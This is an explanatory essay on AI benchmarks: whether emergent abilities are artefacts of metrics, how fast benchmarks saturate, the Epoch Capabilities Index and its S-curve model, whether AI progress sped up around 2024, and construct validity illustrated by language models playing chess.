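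Some measures have better units. A gain of 100 Elo points has the same effect on the predicted odds of winning anywhere on the scale, although it may take far more work at the top than at the bottom. The time a person needs to complete a task is also a meaningful unit if the tasks resemble real work. Indices that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, may cancel out the quirks of individual tests, but they cannot remove a bias that most of the tests share. For instance, if benchmark makers all write questions that are slightly too hard for current models, many score curves will bend at about the same time.

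### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

Researchers have argued over a similar problem in language models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed 137 "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger models have, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three-digit addition as a striking example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%.

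Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps usually come from the metric. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as single digits. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting a whole answer of L tokens right is:

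accuracy = p^L

Its average number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The table shows both for a five-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

If each answer is treated as three digits, the formula gives per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93% for the three models in the addition results. For each tenfold increase in size, whole-answer accuracy rose three times as fast between the two larger models as between the two smaller ones. Per-digit accuracy rose more slowly between the larger two, so the sudden jump disappears on that measure. This is only a rough check on three models, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent.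 There is also no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where a gradual rise might have been visible.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, though their success rate was so low that a smaller test had made them look completely unable to do the arithmetic.

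In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model rates the right option as most likely. Under the second metric, if a model's confidence in the right one of two options rises from 49% to 51%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, barely changes. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared. They also produced a jump where nobody had reported one, in small networks that reconstruct CIFAR-100 pictures, by choosing a metric with a sharp cutoff.

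Berti and colleagues think this argument is overstated. They say that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that a logarithmic axis can make a rise from 10% to 100% look smooth. Some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues reported, including ones in translation and modular arithmetic, remained under metrics that give partial credit.

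The objection about arithmetic shows that token counts don't measure usefulness, but it doesn't make the jump evidence of a sudden change inside the model. A jump is evidence of such a change only if it also appears on a continuous measure, and several later experiments found jumps that do. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams. Performance stayed near chance until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. Then it improved on accuracy, the Brier score and the probability given to the right answer.

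*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that random variation between training runs can affect whether progress looks sudden or gradual. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size, random starting values and the order of their training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which cluster each model fell into.

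Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its final layers and retraining it from 80 random starts. When exam questions made up 5% of the training data, nearly every run failed to produce valid multiple-choice answers. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all reached roughly chance level or better. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the threshold in the accuracy metric had not created them. However, much of what the successful runs learned was the answer format, which is very different from suddenly acquiring knowledge.

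The evidence comes from small or partly reset models because retraining the largest models many times would be too expensive. If large models behave in the same way, the average result over many training runs would be predictable, but the result of any one run would not be. This matters because developers rarely repeat a very expensive run.

Other studies disagree about how common jumps are. Berti and colleagues describe work by Sun and Wang, who examined thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. Averaging over so many models could hide jumps in individual ones. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that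 the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

A jump on an all-or-nothing metric can still matter to users, because a program that gets 90% of the digits right is of little use for adding up a bill. The metric shows when whole answers become reliable, but a sudden rise in it does not show that the model's underlying skill rose just as suddenly.

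### How wide is the human range?

How sudden AI progress seems also depends on the size of the gap between weak human performers and the best ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on any scale that includes other animals, because human brains are nearly identical to one another when compared with those of mice or chimpanzees. Machines might therefore cross it very quickly. Alexander illustrates the idea with an AI that reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, then matches an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

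Katja Grace and AI Impacts reject the argument that human brains are so similar that getting a machine from average to excellent should take little work, and that AI would therefore never spend years "employable but cognitively limited". AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that harmful mutations keep entering the population, so people with nearly the same brain design can differ a lot in ability. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve. The similarity of human brains is therefore a poor guide to how much work that improvement would take.

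AI Impacts acknowledges that this reply also limits what it can conclude from differences between people. The long crossing times in games are more direct evidence. The main exception it gives is the quiz show Jeopardy!, where IBM's Watson took only two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range in Jeopardy! would have taken at least a decade. It also cautions that most of its examples are board games, which may be unusual.

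Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, then found Grace's data convincing too, and looked for ways to reconcile them. One possibility is that brains evolved for tasks like climbing trees and have to play chess in a roundabout way, so most people play almost as badly as possible. Another is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance stays within the human range for a long time. He also considers that the human range may be huge. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference not much smaller than the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. He treats brain size as a very weak proxy for intelligence, so this only makes a wide range more plausible.

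Language models have since provided a test outside games. Yudkowsky has conceded that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. But he added that AI had so far spent less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years, in this range, and that models had arguably reached the lower end only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. Five years is far longer than the single day in Alexander's illustration but far shorter than the decades machines needed in chess and Go.

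The crossing is hard to date because language models are better at some tasks than others. Berti and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on the hardest GPQA science questions, above human experts, but this doesn't show expert-level performance at other work. Alexander's suggestion about strong and weak sub-abilities may apply here too. A model could know more facts than any human and still be within the human range, or below it, at carrying out a long project without supervision.

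Some people who sympathise with Yudkowsky's original view blame the training method for AI's slow crossing of the human range. They argue that learning from human writing quickly brings a model to the level of ordinary writers, that going further is harder because expert examples are scarce, and that a system that learned in another way might still cross the range fast. Others reply that performance has kept rising fairly smoothly as developers have used more computing power, with no obvious slowdown at ordinary human level. Chess and Go are evidence against the first explanation as a general rule, because programs that did not learn by imitating human writing also took decades to cross the range.

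## How fast benchmarks saturate, and whether it is getting faster

There is fairly good evidence that newer AI benchmarks saturate faster than older ones and that AI progress has sped up, at least for prominent tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. People who follow AI often say that the faster progress explains the faster saturation. The evidence that the speed-up is large enough to account for the difference is weaker, because the design of a test can change its lifespan by more than the recent speed-up did.

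### A chart of machines catching up with people

In 2021 Kiela and colleagues published a chart of how quickly AI systems had reached human-level scores on well-known benchmarks. They drew it to argue for Dynabench, a platform whose tests keep changing as models improve. Scientists and journalists have since reused the chart to show that AI progress is accelerating. Kiela and three colleagues updated it in 2023 on the blog of the company Contextual AI.

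Scores on different tests are hard to plot on one axis, so they rescaled each one:

scaled score = (score − human score) / |first baseline − human score|

The rescaling sets the first baseline (the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark) to −1 and the human score to 0. Every curve therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a machine matches the human score.

On ImageNet, for example, the first baseline is the 2010 competition winner, which had a top-5 accuracy of 71.8%. The usual human figure is 94.9%, a gap of 23.1 points. Each later winner's score is its difference from the human figure divided by that gap, so human level is 0. The 2012 winner, with 84.7% accuracy, scores (84.7 − 94.9)/23.1 = −0.44. The 2014 winner scores −0.07 and the 2015 winner scores +0.07, so the curve crosses human level in 2015.

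On the updated chart, models reached human level on GLUE within a year of its launch, and even faster on SuperGLUE, which was supposed to last longer. By 2023 Kiela and colleagues considered HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, basically solved. Among the newer language benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard was the only one on which models were still some way below human level.

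The chart shows when machines match people on a benchmark, which can happen well before the benchmark saturates. That date also depends on the human score, which for ImageNet comes from a single annotator.

The first baseline matters just as much. Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first baseline is 60% on one and 85% on the other. Machines have to gain 30 points to match people on the first test and only five on the second, but the chart shows both gains as a climb from −1 to 0. A steep curve may mean only that machines started close to human level.

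Changes in how researchers test models can also affect how steep the curves are. After OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, researchers began testing models with few or no examples instead of training them on the task first. Kiela and colleagues say this made the newer curves slightly less steep.

A chart that shows only saturated benchmarks also makes recent ones seem to saturate faster than they do. A benchmark from 2021 can appear on a 2023 chart only if it saturated within two years, so the chart omits slower benchmarks from the same year. The time to saturation would seem to be shrinking even if nothing had changed. Avoiding this bias requires tracking every benchmark from a given year, including those that haven't saturated.

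### Benchmarks that never became famous

A chart of well-known benchmarks leaves out most of those that researchers create. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 language and vision benchmarks, using results from Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of benchmark scores. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from at least three different dates. The rest had little recorded use, though the collection was incomplete and may have lacked some of their results.

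Ott and colleagues then grouped the state-of-the-art curves by shape, using a self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar curves close together. They included only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, about one in six. Some benchmarks had more than one metric, so there were 1,079 curves.

| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share |
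|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The 35% is not a saturation rate. Ott and colleagues point out that a curve can go flat because scores have reached the ceiling, because the technology has stopped improving or because researchers have lost interest. They had no reliable ceilings for thousands of benchmarks, so they measured each new record as a share of the total gain so far:

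share of the gain = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first result)

On CIFAR-100, maxout raised the record from 57.49% to 61.43% in 2013. The record in 2020 was 96.08%, so maxout accounts for 3.94 of the 38.59 points gained, or about 10%. Measured this way, the latest record always marks 100% of the gain, however low it is, so a benchmark stuck at 40% can look as saturated as one stuck at 98%. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues has the same weakness.

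The survey shows that charts of famous benchmarks give a narrow view. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. The survey also found that progress on a benchmark often pauses for a long time and then jumps. But its three groups do not compare older benchmarks with newer ones, so they cannot show whether benchmarks were saturating faster. Akhtar and colleagues' finding that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated cannot show this either, because it covers a single point in time.

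Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) examined about 50 benchmarks for its 2023 AI Index, an annual report on the field, and found minimal progress on most of them. *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (Stanford HAI, 2023) reports that the best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and only 0.1 points higher in 2022. Vanessa Parli, who helped to steer the Index, said accuracy on most benchmarks had reached 80% to 90%, which left little room for improvement. Progress on some of them may instead have stalled before saturation, since nobody had established that higher scores were impossible.

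### Three benchmarks since 2025

Scores on newer benchmarks have risen much faster than scores on ImageNet did. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions, and the scores below leave out those with images. The last column shows how long it took for the ratio of right to wrong answers to double, the same measure used in the earlier comparison of chess and image classification.

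| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set) | 1.5 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 1.6 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 13.4% (early 2025) | 61.4% (September 2026) | 5 to 6 months |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 71.8% (2010) | 96.4% (2015) | 18 months |
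| CIFAR-100 | 57.5% (January 2013) | 96.1% (October 2020) | 22 months |

The odds of a correct answer rose about tenfold on both ImageNet and Humanity's Last Exam. This took five years on ImageNet and at most a little over a year and a half on Humanity's Last Exam, which is still far from saturated.

The table supports the claim that prominent benchmarks now saturate faster, but five hand-picked tests cannot show how general the change is. The tests also measure different abilities, and the older systems learned from a fixed training set, while today's models train on vast amounts of other data.

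A change in the questions also complicates the FrontierMath result. The 2025 score comes from the original 50 problems. In June 2026, after an update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

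Corrections cannot explain much of that rise. Suppose the 42% error rate also held for Tier 4, and every error made a right answer impossible. The 5% score in 2025 would then have been about 9% on the sound problems, and the odds would still have doubled every 1.6 months. But a perfect model could then have scored only 58% before the corrections, so scores might have levelled off there and made the benchmark look stagnant.

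The three recent benchmarks cover roughly the same period and were used to test many of the same models. Yet the odds rose three to four times as fast on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 as on Humanity's Last Exam. The general pace of AI progress cannot explain that difference, so the tests themselves, or how developers prepared for them, must have mattered too.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

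To separate the pace of AI progress from the properties of the tests, researchers need to compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a simple statistical model. Each AI model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes in between.

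Benchmarks can be linked through the models they share. Suppose one group of models is tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another group on the medium benchmark and a hard one. The medium benchmark puts both groups on the same scale, even though no model was tested on both the easy and the hard benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that best matched the real scores. They excluded models tested on three or fewer benchmarks.

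Only differences in capability matter, as with Elo ratings, so Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero point and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale has no maximum and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, the puzzle test. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

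| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point improvement raises the WeirdML score by 20 percentage points and the ARC-AGI score by 47. Anyone who watched only ARC-AGI would think the models had improved more than twice as much.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for capability is a simplification. It works fairly well, since the S-curves account for about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But two models with the same capability can get quite different scores on one test. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern.

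Ho and colleagues' capability scale also agrees with a measure from outside the benchmarks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare.

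### From slope to lifespan

The S-curve gives a formula for how long a benchmark takes to go from very hard to nearly mastered. Solving it for capability, with s for the score, gives:

α(C − D) = ln(s / (1 − s))

At a score of 10%, the right-hand side is ln(1/9), or −2.197. At 90% it is ln(9), or +2.197. Capability must therefore rise by 4.39/α between the two. If the best models gain g units of capability a year, then:

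time from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (α × g)

The difficulty D cancels out of the formula. If every question is made harder but the slope stays the same, models start to score well later, but their scores take just as long to rise from 10% to 90%.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. In a shorter account of their work, Ho and colleagues round this to 0.6. The slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI apply to ECI points, so they need converting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the index, which makes one unit about 24 points. WeirdML's slope is then about 1.9 per unit and ARC-AGI's about 5.0:

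WeirdML: 4.39 / (1.9 × 0.6) ≈ 3.9 years

ARC-AGI: 4.39 / (5.0 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 years

These figures are rough because the slopes come from a later version of the index than the one in the paper. The calculation also uses a score range of 0% to 100%, although lucky guesses can keep scores above 0% and errors in the answer key can keep them below 100%.

How steeply a benchmark's score rises depends largely on how much its questions differ in difficulty. The more alike they are, the steeper the rise. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in benchmark design. With 1,000 questions of similar difficulty, a benchmark measures small differences between models very precisely, but only within a narrow range of capability. Varying the difficulty more covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so small differences are harder to detect.

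The same post estimates that a FrontierMath Tier 4 score of 50% would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about four. The calculation is simplified and least reliable near the ends of the scale, but it shows how a test loses precision as scores approach the ceiling.

The formula can also be used to estimate a benchmark's slope from how fast its scores rose. Since late 2024 the best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, the observed rise in scores implies slopes of about 0.41 for FrontierMath Tier 4, 0.37 for ARC-AGI-2 and 0.11 for Humanity's Last Exam. The slope for Humanity's Last Exam may be lower because it covers many academic subjects and its questions probably differ more in difficulty. Another possibility is that models improved faster at mathematics and puzzles than they did overall, which would raise the other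 two estimates. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Did AI progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, and the best fit puts the break at 8 April 2024. The gain was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1).

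A model with two lines always fits at least as well as a model with one, so Epoch AI also compared them on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity. The two-line model scored better on both. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the 17 records, the two-line model scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line model with a smoothly accelerating curve, so the evidence that the pace increased is stronger than the evidence that it changed suddenly in April 2024. The 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

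The later speed-up may partly be a return to an earlier pace. The best score rose from about 109 in December 2021 to about 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or roughly 13 points a year, and then by less than one point in the following 11 months. A straight line through both periods averages the fast rise with the near standstill, so it understates the earlier pace. This reading is uncertain because the early scores have very wide uncertainty ranges, with GPT-4's running from about 115 to 133.

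Ho and colleagues found a similar break in April 2024, when the pace of progress on their own version of the scale rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The two analyses use largely the same benchmark results, so this is not independent confirmation. Their method also falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data with no change of pace. The increase in the real data, a factor of 1.95, was just below the threshold of two that they had set.

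Comparing different measures gives better evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and a score based on WeirdML's second version. Progress on the first three sped up when reasoning models arrived. These models produce long intermediate working before they answer, and developers train them heavily by rewarding correct results. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast.

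WeirdML showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The analysis could also have missed a change, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models. The three measures that showed a speed-up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to check.

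With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record score on the public index had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The trend for other models was six points a year. The 14-point trend predicted a record of about 165 for early September 2026, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Epoch AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 167, which is within that range. The index therefore shows one increase in speed around 2024 and no clear sign of another.

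One recent report describes a further increase. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at one AI laboratory had about doubled. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models, so outsiders cannot check it against public scores. Globaia adds that METR itself thought the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

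All of this assumes that equal steps on the index mean equal amounts of progress. An online essay, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as one from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on the statistical model, so a different model could make the same history look more or less like a speed-up. The time horizons offer some reassurance because they are measured in human working time. By Epoch AI's estimate, their growth also sped up in 2024, though only by 40%.

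People's impressions are also a poor guide to the pace. Many were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the later step was larger on Ho and colleagues' scale, at about 1.0 unit compared with about 0.6. They suggest that the later step felt smaller because many models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also warn that the data for GPT-3 are sparse.

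### What else shortens a benchmark's life

The formula shows how much of any drop in the time benchmarks take to saturate could come from a general speed-up in AI progress. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the pace of progress before and after April 2024.

| Yearly gain in ECI points | WeirdML, 10% to 90% | ARC-AGI, 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 (before) | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 15.5 (after) | 3.5 years | 1.3 years |

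The 1.85-fold speed-up cuts both times by almost half. But WeirdML still takes longer at the faster pace than ARC-AGI would have taken at the old one, because the slopes of the two benchmarks differ by a larger factor, 2.6. If test makers began writing questions that were closer together in difficulty, benchmark lives could shorten just as much with no change in the pace of AI.

A benchmark also saturates sooner if the best score at launch is already high. With ARC-AGI's slope and a gain of 14 points a year, the best score takes about 1.9 years to reach 90% if it starts at 3%, nine months if it starts at 50%, and less than six months if it starts at 70%. Benchmark makers can delay saturation by choosing questions that current models fail. Ho and colleagues found that newer benchmarks have become more difficult, which should have delayed saturation and hidden some of the effect of faster progress.

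Developers can also train models for a particular test or for the skills it needs. In that case, g in the formula is the yearly gain in those skills, which may be much larger than the gain in general capability. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, a difference equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

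That test would detect only some forms of targeted training. It compared nine benchmarks with ten others, and a developer may report a score on a benchmark without having trained for it. It also could not detect training that improves a whole field, such as mathematics, because scores would rise on both reported and unreported benchmarks in that field. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, which is consistent with this broader kind of targeting, but WeirdML is only one benchmark.

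Several benchmarks can also saturate in quick succession even when models improve at a steady rate. If five tests had ARC-AGI's slope and difficulties between 150 and 152 on the index, and models gained a steady 14 points a year, scores on all five would reach 90% within two months of one another, after years in which none had. For this reason, Ho and colleagues warn that a run of saturated benchmarks can be misleading unless researchers know the tests' slopes and relative difficulties.

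## What passing a benchmark shows about ability

A benchmark can saturate without making clear what the models have learned to do. When people treat a score as a milestone, they infer an ability from a task. The best-known example went roughly like this:

1. People need general reasoning to play chess well.
2. A machine plays chess well.
3. Therefore the machine has general reasoning.

Playing chess well does not show that a computer can reason generally, even if people need general reasoning to do it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through positions and scoring them, and it could do nothing else. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog essay from the time of GPT-4, calls chess a proxy. Early researchers wanted to know whether a computer could reason like a person, which was hard to measure, so they used a game that seemed to require reasoning and was easy to score.

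Even in people, skill at a hard task is only partly a sign of general ability. Psychologists have found that chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Much of a master's skill is a store of familiar chess patterns, which are little help with other problems.

A machine may also do the task only in a loose sense. The same essay gives the example of Racter, a simple program credited with a 120-page book of stories and poetry published in 1984. By a generous definition, machines have been publishing fiction ever since, but the book made little sense, and people were interested in it only because a computer had written it.

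A more cautious version of the argument treats a pass as evidence of an ability. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(pass, if it has the ability) / P(pass, if it lacks the ability)

Suppose someone thinks a machine has a 20% chance of being able to reason generally, or odds of 1 to 4. If a machine with that ability would pass the test 80% of the time and one without it 2% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 40 and raises the chance to 91%. If a machine without the ability would also pass 80% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 20%. Chess looked like the first case, but it turned out to be much closer to the second when search programs played it well without being able to reason generally.

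### Tests designed for people

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for abilities that nobody can observe directly, such as reading comprehension. They check whether test scores agree with other measures of the same ability, and whether the scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the page layout.

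A test that works for people may not be valid for machines. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually also remember a client's case and follow a long argument, so the exam does not need to test those skills. Second Thoughts points out that GPT-4 passed the exam even though its memory and extended reasoning were unreliable, and attributes the pass to memorised training material. Whatever the cause, the pass did not show that GPT-4 had the other skills a lawyer needs.

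In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at things adults find difficult, such as board games, but could not match a one-year-old's perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and underrate their difficulty. Abstract reasoning is much newer, so people find it hard even when the problem is fairly simple.

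Recent models show a similar gap. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released about a month before Sonnet 4.5, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on mostly software tasks. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because of poor perception. That difference may have narrowed since, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the best in the world at computer use.

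The paradox is a tendency with many exceptions. Some tasks are hard for both people and machines, and cases where the difficulty differs attract more attention than cases where it matches. Still, the tendency makes a task's difficulty for people a poor guide to what else a machine can do after mastering it.

### How language models play chess

Researchers can use language models to test whether skill at chess goes together with general ability, since developers did not build these models mainly to play chess. Early models were very bad at it. The independent researcher Maxim Saplin had them each play 30 games against a program that picks legal moves at random. None won a game, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves.

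*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) later tested more than 50 models in a similar way. On average, reasoning models won 45.4% of their games against the random player, and other models won 0.7%. The other models lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow instructions, for instance by repeatedly choosing invalid moves. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at medium reasoning effort (reasoning effort controls how much working a model does before it answers). At low effort, it was rated only 758 against a chess engine, on a scale based on the website Chess.com.

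The best models have improved a lot since then. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a website that calibrates models against engines of known strength, gave the following ratings on 15 November 2026. All but the first two models used high reasoning effort.

| OpenAI model | Released | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |
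| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1430 | 39 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1072 | 62 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1148 | 30 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 378 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |

These ratings are on the scale used by Lichess, a chess website whose ratings run higher than FIDE's. The site estimates that Astra's 1996 corresponds to a FIDE rating of about 1763, which is the level of a good club player and far below that of a grandmaster. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating of the models, 2243, but it has played only 13 games.

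GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is the clearest sign that a model can be much better at chess than its general ability would suggest. It is much weaker than GPT-5.4 at most other work, yet the Elo formula predicts that GPT-5.4 would score only about five points in 100 games against it. Training data is one possible explanation, but including games by skilled players is not enough to make a model play well in this test. GPT-4 has a rating of 6, even though its training data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, according to an OpenAI paper highlighted by Simon Willison (2024).

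GPT-5.5's low rating may not mean that it knew less about chess than earlier models. Kolasani and colleagues found that results varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation, so a model may play badly because the setup suits it poorly. This sensitivity is also a problem for construct validity, because a test of reasoning should not depend heavily on how testers present the board.

Even a small rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. If these mistakes were independent, GPT-5.5 would attempt at least one illegal move in about 68% of 40-move games, and Astra in about 18%. A conventional chess engine generates its moves from the rules, so it never has this problem.

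Specialised training can also produce chess skill without much general ability. In *ChessArena*, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on chess and brought its play close to that of much larger reasoning models. None of the 13 models in their main comparison beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. That result no longer holds for the newest models, since the Lichess-based list rates Maia-1100 at 1628, well below Astra.

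Epoch AI generates new chess positions to avoid familiar ones. Its benchmark has 100 puzzles, each with a single best move. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) reports that the best frontier model solved less than 40% of them at launch that December. Five human players, each given only about 20 puzzles, solved between 40% and 75%. The human baseline is rough because these samples were small and a player rated 2035 scored 75% while one rated 2265 scored 50%.

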